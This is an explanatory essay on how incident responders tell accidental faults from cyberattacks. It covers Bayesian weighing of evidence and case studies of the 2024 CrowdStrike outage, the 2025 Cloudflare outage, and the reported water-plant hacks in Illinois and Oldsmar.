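# Telling accidents from attacks in cybersecurity incident response

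## How responders decide between a fault and an attack

When an organisation's computers, or the machines they control, stop behaving as they should, incident responders find out what happened, limit the damage and get things running again. Early on, they have to decide whether they are dealing with a fault or an attack. A fault is an unintended failure, such as one caused by a software bug, a worn part, a wrong setting or an operator's mistake. An attack is an act meant to harm a system or use it without permission.

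An attacker may be an insider, someone who already has legitimate access, usually an employee or a contractor. In some settings, insiders are more likely than outsiders to be responsible. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, reported that insiders were the most common cause of the few known successful sabotages of industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves.

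Organisations define "incident" differently. The current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), SP 800-61 Revision 3, is Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues' *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025). It defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, and an adverse event as one with a bad consequence, whatever the cause. A cybersecurity incident must endanger information or a system "without lawful authority", or break or threaten to break the law or a security policy. By that definition, a crash caused by an unintentional bug is usually only an adverse event. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025), the yearly count from the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, uses the word more broadly and includes the case of a digger driver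 who cuts a cable by mistake. The broad sense suits this subject better, because responders have to start work before they know whether they are dealing with a fault or an attack.

### What failed, who caused it, and what they wanted

Suppose a pump at a waterworks stops. The immediate cause may simply be that the industrial controller, a small computer that runs the pump, carried out a stop command. Responders would still need to find out who or what sent it. The command may have come from the engineer on duty, somebody with the engineer's password, a badly written script, or an AI agent (an AI model that carries out tasks by running commands) working on something else. Identifying the sender doesn't establish what the sender intended. The engineer, for example, may have meant to stop a different pump.

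People often confuse root cause, attribution and intent. The root cause is the first event or condition without which the failure would not have happened. Attribution is finding out who or what caused an incident. Intent is what the actor was trying to achieve.

*Act and Actor Attribution in Cyberspace* (2014) gives the example of an officer on a day's leave who cannot get through to her bank. A few days later, she reads that hackers have hit several of the largest banks. An Islamist group has claimed responsibility, researchers disagree about the claim, and a US senator blames Iran. She wonders who did it and whether it counts as an attack.

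Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three levels. The tactical level covers how an intrusion worked technically, the operational level covers the attack's overall design and the attacker's profile, and the strategic level covers who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from the tactical level to the strategic. Investigators can often establish how an intruder got in from traces on the machines, but they have to form and test hypotheses about motive. No level covers whether an incident was an attack at all, because the process usually starts from an "indicator of compromise", a technical trace of malicious activity.

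Rid and Buchanan point out that the damage an attacker causes may not match what the attacker intended. After a destructive attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, executives suspected that the attackers had also tried and failed to sabotage the systems controlling oil production. An intruder who does not know the network can also break something by accident while looking around. A minor power cut might therefore be a warning shot, a failed attempt at something much larger, or a by-product of reconnaissance. All three are attacks, since somebody was using the system without permission, but only the warning shot was meant to cause a minor power cut.

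### Two ways to be wrong

The distinction matters because faults and attacks need different remedies. *Next Generation Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Barbeau, Carle and colleagues, 2019) considers attackers who forge the measurements that a control system relies on. The symptoms may be almost identical to those of a broken sensor. Replacing the sensor solves the problem if it is broken, but if someone is falsifying its readings, technicians replace a working sensor and the attack continues.

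Responders miss an attack when they mistake it for a fault, and the harm grows with time. Nelson and colleagues warn that responders who skip the search for signs of compromise on other machines, or do it superficially, may let an incident continue there indefinitely. Money also affects how far a company investigates. Rid and Buchanan observe that a company may decide to look no further if an intrusion has done no obvious damage.

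The opposite error is to mistake a fault for an attack. While the security team copies disks and checks accounts, the bug goes unfixed and the service stays down. Staff may disconnect healthy systems, and someone innocent may get the blame. The NIST guidance acknowledges that even in a real attack, a thorough investigation can conflict with a quick return to normal operations.

Responders can hedge to some extent by saving the logs and a copy of the disk before a repair. This is easy and lets them investigate the cause after the service is back. But someone still has to choose what to do in the first hour, usually with little evidence.

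### What responders look at

The change record, which logs updates, repairs and new settings with their times, is a good place to start. Faulty software changes and updates were involved in 29 of the 188 European telecom incidents that Naydenov and colleagues counted for 2024, and accounted for more lost user hours than any other technical cause. If a failure starts minutes after an update and stops when engineers reverse it, the update very probably caused the failure. That doesn't show whether somebody tampered with the update. NIST's examples of incidents include an attacker compromising a supplier's software, which the supplier then distributes to its customers.

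System and network logs record which accounts logged in, which commands ran and which machines exchanged data. They are limited evidence of who used an account, because a login with a stolen password produces the same entry as a login by the owner. An intruder with enough access can also alter the logs. Rid and Buchanan mention tools that change timestamps, though they call such tricks uncommon. This is a reason to compare several logs, and to send copies to a separate server as the NIST guidance recommends.

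Investigators search for known traces of an attack, such as an internet address that attackers have used before or a file whose "hash", a short value computed from its contents, matches that of a known malicious program. They also look for suspicious behaviour, such as a run of deceptive emails followed by unauthorised remote connections. Finding such evidence shows that someone got in, but not that the intruder caused this particular failure, since an infected machine can still fail because of a worn-out disk.

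The pattern of failures across machines can be strong evidence of a fault or an attack. If every computer running one version of a program goes down within an hour while neighbouring computers on another version keep working, the shared version is the likely cause. A bad update can do this on a huge scale, as one from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024. Failures concentrated on the most valuable machines look more deliberate, although parts from one bad batch also fail in clusters.

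Responders can also send someone to the site to compare the physical gauge with the number on the operator's screen and look for a cut cable or a forced cabinet. The comparison helps distinguish a real change in the process from a false reading, but a false reading could be due to either a fault or a forgery. Broken machinery does not rule out an attack, because malicious code can wear equipment out, as Stuxnet did to Iranian uranium centrifuges.

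Responders also draw on intelligence about known groups' tools, habits and usual targets. Nelson and colleagues recommend it partly because it can flag activity that would otherwise pass as harmless. But it can also mislead, because an investigator who already has a suspect can easily read ambiguous traces as that suspect's work. Rid and Buchanan note that clues such as a program's language settings or the hours its makers worked are fairly easy to fake.

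### Where the guidance puts the decision

In NIST's guidance, the choice between fault and attack falls under two of six cybersecurity functions, Detect and Respond. Under Detect, analysts study anomalies, which may have "benign or malicious foundations", compare them with set criteria and known false positives, and decide whether to declare an incident. Under Respond, a preliminary review checks that a cybersecurity incident really has occurred, so responders can still withdraw the declaration. A fuller analysis then reconstructs the order of events, looks for the people or groups involved, and seeks the root cause.

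The 2025 revision of NIST's incident response guidance does not give responders a method for weighing one clue against another. The NIST team deliberately left out detailed procedures, judging that they change too often for a fixed document. The gap already existed in 2018, when *Review of Human Decision-making during Incident Analysis* (Spring and Illari, 2018) examined advice from international standards bodies, the global forum of response teams and the US intelligence community. Its scope explicitly included telling apparent accidents from malicious acts. The review found plenty of advice on how to carry out particular tasks, but little on which to do first when time is short or how to interpret the results.

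### Weighing a clue

Probability theory offers a rule for the interpreting part. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is:

P(attack | clue) / P(fault | clue) = [P(attack) / P(fault)] × [P(clue | attack) / P(clue | fault)]

The left side is the odds of an attack given the clue. The first bracket is the prior odds, which come from the base rate, the share of failures of this kind that turn out to be attacks. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the clue is under an attack than under a fault.

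If the prior odds of an attack are 1 to 20, then 100 of every 2,100 failures are attacks and 2,000 are faults. A login from an unfamiliar country the night before might turn up in half of the attacks and 5% of the faults, which would make it ten times as likely under attack. It would then turn up in 50 attacks and 100 faults, so a failure that follows such a login would still be twice as likely to be a fault as an attack. Multiplying the prior odds by ten gives the same result, since 10 to 20 is 1 to 2, or a probability of one third that the failure is an attack.

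Now suppose the change record shows an update ten minutes before the failure, and that this timing is twenty times likelier under a fault than under an attack. The odds of an attack fall from 1:2 to 1:40. A search that finds nothing is also evidence against an attack, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to find an attacker. If a scan would catch 60% of attackers and never raises a false alarm, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.4, which lowers the odds of an attack but is far from ruling one out.

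Responders can multiply the likelihood ratios of several clues only when the clues are independent, both given a fault and given an attack. Two alarms set off by the same login count as one clue. A clever attacker can also make the symptoms resemble those of a fault. The likelihood ratio of the symptoms then drops towards 1, and responders have to look for evidence that the attacker does not control.

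Responders need to weigh the harm of each possible error as well as the odds of an attack, because a false alarm and a missed attack are rarely equally harmful. By a simple calculation, it makes sense to treat the case as an attack when the odds of attack exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed attack. At odds of 1 to 2, that means hunting for an intruder if missing one would do more than twice as much harm as an unnecessary hunt, which is almost certainly true for a chemical plant but probably not for an office printer.

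Rid and Buchanan warn in a footnote that formal models can hide a lack of insight behind false precision. That criticism is fair when someone reports a 46.4% chance of sabotage based on guessed likelihoods. Researchers in Delft have nonetheless built a full probability model for a floodgate. I think Bayes' rule is still useful, if only because a responder who uses it has to ask how often the clue would appear without an attack.

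### Where the prior odds come from

Some base rates are available. Of the 188 significant telecom incidents that European regulators reported to ENISA for 2024, 113 were system failures, 35 were human errors, 25 were natural events such as storms and floods, and 15 were malicious. The odds of an attack were therefore 15 to 173, or about 1 to 11.5. From 2012 to 2024 the odds were lower, at about 1 to 16, with 114 malicious incidents out of 1,930.

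The same figures yield a rough likelihood ratio. Cut cables featured in 41 of the incidents in 2024, 7 of them malicious. They featured in 47% of the malicious incidents and 20% of the others, a ratio of about 2.4. A cut cable therefore raised the odds of an attack from 1:11.5 to roughly 1:5, so most incidents with cut cables were still not malicious.

These figures are a poor guide to a crashed server, though, because most of the malicious incidents in 2024 were physical, with three cases of arson and three of cable theft besides the seven cuts. The reports also cover only significant incidents, and 178 of the 188 were service outages, so a spy who read traffic for a year without interrupting anything would hardly register. The count also cannot correct for the most important error here, since an attack that the operator mistook for a fault is recorded as a system failure.

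Reporting rules can also affect the share of incidents recorded as attacks. *Incident Reporting* (2026), a blog post from Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at, examines ENISA's wider statistics, which pool telecoms with other sectors. System failures had dominated these statistics for years until malicious actions suddenly overtook them in 2025. ENISA did not explain the change. Otmar Lendl, who wrote the post, suspects that new EU reporting rules are at least partly responsible, and notes that in Austria voluntary reports show a much higher rate of malicious activity than mandatory ones. Lendl does not think the pooled figures are fit for decision making.

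The table a responder uses for the starting odds can matter more than the clue. If a clue is ten times likelier under an attack than under a fault, the probability of an attack is about 46% with the 2024 telecom odds, 39% with the thirteen-year odds, and 91% with even odds, which is roughly what the pooled 2025 figures would suggest. The three results would be close only if the clue were much stronger, hundreds of times likelier under one explanation than the other.

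## The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 and the Cloudflare outage of 2025

At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a configuration update to Windows computers running Falcon, its program for detecting intruders. Computers that loaded the update crashed to a blue screen, and many crashed again every time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Technical Details on Today's Outage* (2024), but many of the computers that had already loaded it could not stay running long enough to download the corrected version.

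The CrowdStrike outage took down about 8.5 million Windows machines. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reported Microsoft's estimate that this was under 1% of all Windows devices, but they included computers in hospitals, airlines, banks and emergency call centres. The cause was a fault, but in the first hours many people thought it was an attack, including some of those responsible for the computers.

### Who suspected an attack, and why

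At the University of Maryland Medical System, calls began flooding the help desk at around 1:30 a.m. local time (05:30 UTC). For the next 40 minutes, the chief information officer, Joel Klein, thought ransomware had hit the hospitals. Journal of AHIMA's *What HI Professionals Can Learn from a Corrupted Software Update* connects this belief to the attack five months earlier on Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims and payments across the United States. About 20,000 of the organization's computers failed within 90 minutes of the first one receiving the file, and they showed only the blue screen.

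Jeffrey Ferranti, the chief digital officer of Duke University Health System, woke to a text about dead computers and had the same first thought, as did other hospital executives (Bruce, 2024, *The questions health system CIOs have after the global IT outage*).

Klein changed his mind when he heard that Baltimore County's 911 system was down too, and then airlines and other hospitals. He remembers a sigh of relief. The spread of the outage was good evidence against what he had feared, since a gang that had broken into one hospital group's network would not also have stopped the airlines. It was much weaker evidence against an attack on a supplier they all shared. In July 2021, the ransomware group REvil had exploited a flaw in Kaseya's remote management software, causing downtime at more than 1,000 companies that had little in common except the software.

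When Jen Easterly, then director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), heard about the CrowdStrike outage at around 2 a.m., she thought "this is exactly what China wants to do", Utility Dive reported. She had in mind Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that has infiltrated American infrastructure networks. The longer version of her remark in CyberScoop makes it doubtful that she suspected Chinese sabotage, though the short version could easily be quoted that way. She added that China would have done it without rolling back the updates, and she was speaking in August, when the cause was widely known.

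At a hearing in September, Mark Green, who chaired the House Committee on Homeland Security, said one would expect "malicious and sophisticated nation-state actors" to carefully execute an outage of this scale, though he accepted that the cause was a mistake. The hearing transcript is *An Outage Strikes* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025).

The public had less to go on. Headlines asked whether this was a cyberattack or an outage, according to Cisco Talos' *Threat Source newsletter July 25 2024* (2024), which suggests that films and stock pictures have taught people to associate a blue screen with hacking. NDTV carried an Agence France-Presse report on social media users who announced a world war or accused the World Economic Forum of plotting the outage. Some of the more sober coverage probably added to the confusion. DW's *Australia* (2024) and Reuters' *Australia warns of malicious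 websites after cyber outage* (2024) both used the phrase "cyber outage" in their headlines, which a hurried reader could take to mean either an attack or an accident.

### The first denials

The computers failed during the working afternoon in Australia, and an Australian official seems to have been among the first to address publicly whether the outage was an attack. At 4.46 p.m. in Sydney (06:46 UTC), 79 minutes after CrowdStrike withdrew the file, the news site Cyber Daily added to its live report a statement from Michelle McGuinness, the National Cyber Security Coordinator: "There is no information to suggest it is a cyber security incident." The site introduced this as confirmation that the incident was not a cyberattack, but McGuinness had described only the evidence so far. She attributed the outage to a technical issue with a third-party platform.

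At 07:08 UTC the same live report relayed a CrowdStrike notice that someone had shared on Reddit. According to the notice, the company's engineers had identified a "content deployment" related to the crashes and reversed it. The notice did not mention attacks. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, publicly ruled out an attack at 09:45 UTC, more than four hours after the reversal. Associated Press' *Cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike said an issue that has caused major disruptions* (2024) carried the company's denial at 5:59 a.m., presumably US Eastern time, which would be 14 minutes later. Kurtz also wrote "This was not a cyberattack" in *To Our Customers and Partners*, an apology published that day.

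Britain's National Cyber Security Centre agreed the same day in its *Statement on major IT outage*. The American agency, CISA, blamed the update in its first alert, *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024), issued at 15:30 UTC.

CrowdStrike had therefore withdrawn the file at about the same time the calls began in Maryland. Klein believed the cause was ransomware for 40 minutes, all of them after CrowdStrike had made the repair but before it had publicly explained the problem.

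### How the update crashed the machines

Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. An error there crashes the whole computer, while an error in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program. CrowdStrike updates Falcon's code fairly rarely and in stages. It sends out new detection patterns much more often, in files that the code reads as data. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told the House committee under oath that the company released 10 to 12 of these content updates a day, and that each went to all customers in one session.

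The problem began in February 2024, when CrowdStrike added a feature to version 7.11 of the Falcon sensor, the part installed on customers' machines, to detect attackers misusing "named pipes", channels that pass data between Windows programs. The feature's definition had 21 input fields, but CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the code feeding those fields supplied only 20 values.

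Nobody noticed the missing value for five months, because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never needed to look the value up. CrowdStrike's automated tests used a fixed set of 12 cases, all with the same wildcard. The feature also passed a stress test, and the first several files that CrowdStrike sent to customers worked.

On 19 July the company sent a new version of the file, called Channel File 291, with two more patterns. One of them specified a particular value to look for in the 21st field. Before release, a program called the Content Validator checked the new patterns against the written definition, which allowed for 21 fields, and passed them. The program could only catch patterns that broke the definition, and the definition itself was wrong about the sensor.

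A customer's computer crashed the next time Windows notified the sensor about a named pipe. The sensor had a list of 20 memory addresses, one for each value, but the new pattern made it look for a 21st, and no code checked whether the list was that long. The sensor therefore performed an out-of-bounds read, taking whatever was in memory just after the list and treating it as an address. In the crash that CrowdStrike analysed, that address did not point to valid memory, and Windows halted. Because Falcon's driver loads early in startup to catch malicious programs that also start early, the computer crashed again when it restarted with the faulty file still on the disk.

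CrowdStrike attributes the crash to a combination of the mismatch, the missing length check and the missing test. In the strict sense, the root cause is the mismatch, which had been on customers' machines since February. The update of 19 July triggered the crash. An investigator who searches the change record only for the day of the failure will find that update but miss the older defect.

### What pointed to a fault

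The crashes affected only Windows machines running Falcon version 7.11 or later that were online between 04:09 and 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Macs and Linux machines running Falcon were unaffected. So were Windows machines that had been switched off overnight and turned on after 05:27, even if they were next to one that had crashed. The start and end of that period both matched entries in CrowdStrike's change record.

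An intruder would have struggled to produce that pattern. Someone working through a network would have reached some machines sooner than others and some not at all, and would have had no reason to spare every computer that came online at 05:30. Investigators could be about as sure that the update triggered the crashes as they can be of anything on the first day.

The crashed machines also held evidence. Windows can save a copy of its memory when it crashes, and CrowdStrike opened one of these copies with a standard debugging tool. The tool's automatic summary identified CrowdStrike's driver as the module that had made the invalid memory read. The analysts also found a list of 20 valid addresses followed by a 21st value that was not a valid address, as the explanation requires. David Weston of Microsoft had already published an analysis of the crash, so this part of the account does not depend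 on CrowdStrike's word.

### Could someone have hijacked the update?

If an attacker had taken control of CrowdStrike's release system and sent out a file designed to crash computers, the same machines would have crashed in the same 78 minutes. The change record would have shown an update at 04:09, and the debugger would have shown the same driver. All the evidence in the last three paragraphs therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for telling a faulty update from a hijacked one.

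A fault was more likely at the outset, because vendors break their customers' computers by accident more often than attackers seize vendors' release systems. Eric Swalwell, the senior Democrat at the hearing, recalled that a bad update from the security company Symantec had caused blue screens in 2007. But Kaseya was a more recent precedent for an attack, and it would have been rash to rule out a hijack on base rates alone.

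Different evidence rules out different kinds of tampering. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) describes how the company protects these files on their way to customers. The sensor accepts a connection only if the server presents the expected certificate, which stops an impostor from posing as CrowdStrike's cloud. The sensor then computes a hash of the file, compares it with the hash CrowdStrike supplied, and repeats the comparison before loading the file from disk. Only an administrator can change the folder that holds the file, and attempts to alter it trigger an alert.

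These measures make it very hard to swap the file in transit or on the customer's machine. They protect much less against someone inside CrowdStrike, because the sensor gets both the file and the hash from the company's cloud. An intruder who controlled that cloud, or an employee with permission to publish, could have sent a harmful file with a matching hash.

Ruling that out requires company records showing who wrote the two patterns, which account released them, and whether customers received the file the engineers had built. Outsiders have mostly had to rely on what CrowdStrike says. Meyers testified that the incident was not a cyberattack, that the release was part of a standard process, and that AI had not made the decision to launch it. A security company has an obvious reason to blame a bug rather than a break-in, but Meyers was under oath, and the company had given a detailed account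 that a single leaked log could contradict.

The mechanism would also be an odd choice for a saboteur. He would have needed to know about a mismatch that CrowdStrike's own tests had missed for five months, and then to write a rule that used the 21st field but still looked like a plausible way to catch malicious named pipes. A well-informed insider could have done it. The withdrawal also counts against an outside hijacker, which gives Easterly's remark about rolling back the updates some force. Someone who had seized the release system to do damage would have tried to keep CrowdStrike from using it, but CrowdStrike was using it normally 78 minutes later.

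CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reports that the company's analysis and a third-party review confirmed that a "threat actor" could not exploit the bug. This finding doesn't tell us whether anyone triggered the bug on purpose. It concerns whether an attacker could use the out-of-bounds read to run their own code or gain extra privileges on a machine, and an attacker who only wanted to crash computers would have needed neither.

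The combined evidence makes a hijack very unlikely, mainly because of the release records and the history of the defect. Customers could not see either on the morning of 19 July.

### Criminals move in

Real attacks followed within hours. By 7:30 p.m. Eastern time on 19 July, CISA was warning that criminals were still using the outage for phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to steal passwords or plant malicious programs. Center for Internet Security's *CrowdStrike Falcon Outage Exploited for Social Engineering* (2024) describes others registering web addresses that looked like those of CrowdStrike's support pages. Reuters reported that the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, warned on 20 July about websites and "unofficial code" that claimed to help with recovery.

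A file called "crowdstrike-hotfix.zip" posed as a repair but contained malware that let hackers monitor a device remotely, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *‘Worse than a cyberattack’*. CrowdStrike's intelligence team reported on 20 July that a fake hotfix contained HijackLoader, a program attackers use to load other malware. CISA also passed on a report of malicious activity that appeared to target CrowdStrike's customers in Latin America.

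Criminals had a receptive audience for fake repair downloads because thousands of technicians were looking for a quick way to restore crashed computers, and the genuine method was slow. In Maryland, staff spent 3,000 person-hours over three days visiting more than 50 sites, at first typing a 48-digit recovery key into each locked computer by hand.

An investigator who examined a computer the following week might have found both the faulty channel file and malware with CrowdStrike's name on it, and would have needed the file timestamps to see that the malware came after the crash.

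### Cloudflare's engineers suspect an attack

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between many websites and their visitors, delivering pages faster and filtering out hostile traffic. On 18 November 2025, most of its core traffic stopped flowing, and visitors to its customers' sites got an error page. Cloudflare (2025) published a long account the same day, calling the outage its worst since 2019. This time, the vendor's own engineers wrongly suspected an attack.

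Cloudflare staff thought the 2025 outage was a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker overwhelms a target with traffic from many machines. Cloudflare defends its customers against these attacks, and there had recently been a series of very large ones known as Aisuru. In the incident's internal chat room, staff worried that this was another.

The real cause was a file that had grown too big. Cloudflare's Bot Management system scores each request by how likely it is to come from a program rather than a person. Its machine learning model uses the traits listed in a "feature file". A database query rebuilds the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every machine on its network.

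At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database permissions so that users could see details of some underlying tables they already had access to. The query that built the feature file retrieved a table's columns without specifying the database. After the change, it also returned columns from the underlying tables, which filled the file with duplicates. The software that handled web traffic had room for 200 features, far more than the 60 or so in use. When a file with more than 200 arrived, the newer version of that software hit an error it had no code to handle and stopped.

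Cloudflare's service repeatedly failed and recovered because the company was introducing the database change gradually, one part of the cluster at a time. Every five minutes, the query produced a bad file if it ran on a part that already had the change, or a good one if it ran on another part, so the whole network could fail or recover each time. A bug like this would normally keep the service down, and Cloudflare's engineers considered the repeated recoveries very unusual for an internal error. An attacker sending traffic in waves could easily produce the same pattern.

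Then the company's status page went down. Cloudflare hosts this page entirely outside its own network, so a fault inside the network should not have affected it. Some of the engineers concluded that an attacker might be targeting both the network and the page. Cloudflare says the page's failure was a coincidence.

If an internal fault could not affect the status page, they were right to think that its failure at that moment made an attack more likely. Their reasoning was weaker in assuming that the page was unlikely to fail by itself. A status page gets a very large number of visitors during an outage, and that alone might make it more likely to fail than on a normal day, although Cloudflare does not offer this explanation.

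Other symptoms were also confusing. The trouble first seemed to be in Workers KV, a storage service that several other Cloudflare products rely on, and the team investigated high traffic and errors there from 11:32 to 13:05. They tried redirecting traffic and limiting accounts, which made sense for an overload but did not fix the file. Customers on an older version of the traffic software saw no error pages. Instead, all their traffic received a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots began turning away real people.

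### What corrected them, and how long it took

Cloudflare's automated tests detected the problem at 11:31. The company's account gives both 11:20 and 11:28 as the start of the failures. At 13:05 the engineers made Workers KV and a login service bypass the current traffic software, and errors fell. By 13:37 they were confident that the Bot Management file was the trigger. Cloudflare does not say when they abandoned the idea of an attack, but they had almost certainly done so by then, so the mistaken theory lasted at most about two hours.

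The engineers seem to have ruled out an attack from several clues rather than one. The on-and-off pattern stopped once the database change had reached the whole cluster and every new file was bad. The engineers also traced the errors to one module. The decisive test came at 14:24, when they stopped producing new files and tried an older one, and the service recovered. They sent the old file to the whole network, and by 14:30 most traffic was flowing. The last services came back at 17:06.

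Some of the evidence against a flood was visible from outside Cloudflare. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis November 18 2025* (2025) reports that from about 11:30, the company's monitoring of internet services showed requests reaching Cloudflare's servers but returning "500" errors, which mean that a server failed while processing a request. Trouble on the network path would more likely have caused lost or timed-out connections. The errors are only moderate evidence against a flood, because an attacker can also overload servers with requests that look legitimate.

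In hindsight, the five-minute rhythm was a better clue than it seemed. Failures and recoveries that begin on a fixed schedule suggest a scheduled job, and the engineers could have listed the jobs that sent something to the whole network every five minutes. This was harder to recognize during the outage, which was the worst in six years.

### Why one vendor knew and the other didn't

CrowdStrike's change record contained one obvious possible cause, an update that went to everyone at once. The crashes started straight away, and the machines that crashed were the ones that had received it. Customers had no such record. A hospital that checked its own recent changes would probably have found nothing, because the file arrived automatically and the hospital had no way to delay it.

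Access to a change record is not much help if the change that matters looks irrelevant. Cloudflare's engineers had the record, and it included the right entry, made less than half an hour before the first errors. But the entry was for a change to a database permission, which on its face had nothing to do with websites going down. To make the connection, they had to trace the permission to a query, the query to a file, and the file to a module in the traffic software.

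Releasing changes in stages reduces the damage from a fault, but it can also obscure the kind of clear pattern that made the CrowdStrike crashes so easy to trace. CrowdStrike was right to adopt staged releases after its outage, because a bad file that reaches 1% of customers first can be stopped before it reaches the rest. At Cloudflare, the gradual introduction of the database change made the failures come and go, which was confusing, but it gave no protection because the feature file itself still went to the whole network at once.

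The two false alarms had different consequences. Klein's mistake did little harm, because CrowdStrike had already withdrawn the file and was on the phone to the hospitals at around 2 a.m. Without that call, he said, they would have had to decide whether to wipe the machines and reinstall everything. At Cloudflare, nobody else was working on the repair, so the bad file kept going out during any time the engineers spent on a nonexistent attacker.

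Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025, which lasted about 25 minutes. Cloudflare traced it to configuration changes its staff were making to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React Server Components, a widely used web technology. CrowdStrike's faulty update had also been a response to newly observed attack techniques. When systems fail soon after news of a new threat, it is natural to suspect an attack, because the news makes one more likely. The news also makes accidental faults more likely, because defenders hurry to change their own systems.

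## The reported hacks of water plants in Illinois and Florida

The false alarms at the Maryland hospitals and at Cloudflare were over within hours. Two reported attacks on small American water utilities took much longer to sort out, because officials called them attacks before anyone had investigated. In Illinois in 2011, federal investigators corrected the report after 13 days. In Florida, officials announced an attack in February 2021, but serious public doubts came only in the spring of 2023, and nobody has fully explained in public what happened.

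### A login from Russia

Jim Mimlitz's company had helped set up the remote control system at the Curran-Gardner Public Water District, near Springfield, Illinois. In June 2011 he was on holiday in Russia with his family when someone from the district called and asked him to check some data. He logged in, checked the data and gave his advice. According to Associated Press (2011), he didn't mention where he was.

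Months later, one of the district's pumps failed. A repairman checked the logs and found a login under Mimlitz's name from a Russian internet address. The district told a state agency, and the news reached the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center. On 10 November the center said in a note entitled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion" that an intruder using a Russian address had switched the control system on and off until the pump burnt out.

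The login was real, and so was the broken pump. The stolen password and the connection between the two events were guesses.

The five-month gap should have made people more cautious. Suppose a harmless but odd-looking login turns up at a plant like this in one week out of fifty, a rate I made up for illustration. A repairman who checks only the week before a failure will find one 2% of the time. If he goes back 22 weeks, he will find at least one about 36% of the time (1 − 0.98²²). Even if every attacker left such a login, the longer search would be less than three times as likely to find one after an attack as after a fault. For the one-week search, the ratio could be as high as fifty. Whatever the true rate, an odd login is weaker evidence when someone had to search a long way back to find it.

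Mimlitz told the Associated Press that investigators could have settled the matter at the start by calling him. A guilty contractor might also have given an innocent explanation for the login, so investigators would have needed to check his answer. They could easily have done so with the district, where someone had asked him to log in.

Instead, the story spread after Joe Weiss, a security consultant, wrote about the center's reports on his blog and gave them to journalists. The pump incident became known as possibly the first successful cyberattack on American infrastructure. A Department of Homeland Security (DHS) source later said in IT World Canada's *No evidence of cyberattack on U.S. water facility* that the reports were raw and inconclusive, but their title did not indicate this. The Christian Science Monitor noted that the discovery of Stuxnet had made people much more sensitive to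 attacks on industrial equipment, which also made a calm reading of the reports less likely.

ICS-CERT, the DHS team that handled incidents in industrial control systems, heard about the note on 16 November. It obtained a log file from the center and found nothing in it to support the claim of an intrusion. It then sent a team to the plant, in coordination with the FBI, to interview staff, inspect the equipment and collect more logs. Mimlitz talked to investigators for nearly four hours.

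ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report*, published on 23 November 2011, states that ICS-CERT and the FBI "found no evidence" of an intrusion into the control system, though they could have missed one. They concluded more firmly that there had been no malicious or unauthorised traffic from Russia or any other foreign source. They still didn't know why the pump had failed, but they could reject the story about the login because the login had an innocent explanation.

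### The lye setting at Oldsmar

Oldsmar is a city of about 15,000 people near Tampa, Florida. Its water plant uses sodium hydroxide, or lye, to control the water's acidity. Supervisors often connected to the plant's computers remotely to monitor the system.

At 8:00 a.m. on Friday 5 February 2021, somebody connected briefly to the computer system at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, and staff saw no cause for concern. At 1:30 p.m., according to the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office's *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (2021), an operator watched a second remote user open several functions and raise the lye setting from 100 parts per million to 11,100. The operator changed it back immediately. City officials said the altered water would have taken more than a day to reach anyone, and that acidity alarms would have gone off first.

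Sheriff Bob Gualtieri announced the incident on the Monday. "Someone hacked into the system, not just once but twice," he said, as quoted in Connecticut Public's *FBI Called In After Hacker Tries To Poison Tampa-Area City's Water* (2021). He had no suspect and didn't know whether the breach came from inside the United States. His office's press release described an "unlawful" intrusion and said the investigation was continuing, but detectives didn't publicly question whether someone had broken in.

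The next day WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, raised another possibility in *Considerations Regarding Oldsmar, Florida Water Treatment Plant Compromise* (2021), "an authorized connection with an intentional change to an unintentional value". An operator might have meant to change 100 to 111 and failed to delete the old zeros. Typing 111 over only the first digit of 100 produces 11100, which favours a slip, since a poisoner could have picked any large number. But WaterISAC still treated the remote connection as undisputed.

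### How the hedges disappeared

On 11 February the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and a centre that shares security information among state and local governments issued a joint advisory, *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility* (2021). They stated as fact that "unidentified cyber actors" had gained unauthorised access and increased the lye, but were more cautious about how the actors got in. They wrote that poor passwords and an outdated version of Windows were "likely" to have helped, and that it was "possible" the actors had used a desktop-sharing program such as TeamViewer.

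A version of the text quoted in CWEA's *Florida Hacking an Important Reminder About Cybersecurity Training* also warned that the use of TeamViewer "cannot be confirmed at present date". But SoS-VO's summary of the federal recommendations, *CISA, FBI Share Recommendations After Water Treatment Hack*, said that its use had been confirmed. Two years later, CyberScoop reported in *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* that its use had never been confirmed.

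Idaho National Laboratory used the incident as a case study in its *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), which the US Department of Energy funded. The report identified six attack techniques and 23 "observables", meaning signs that staff might have noticed. The laboratory worked from public accounts and had no new evidence that an attack had taken place. It assumed there had been one and listed the signs that would go with each technique.

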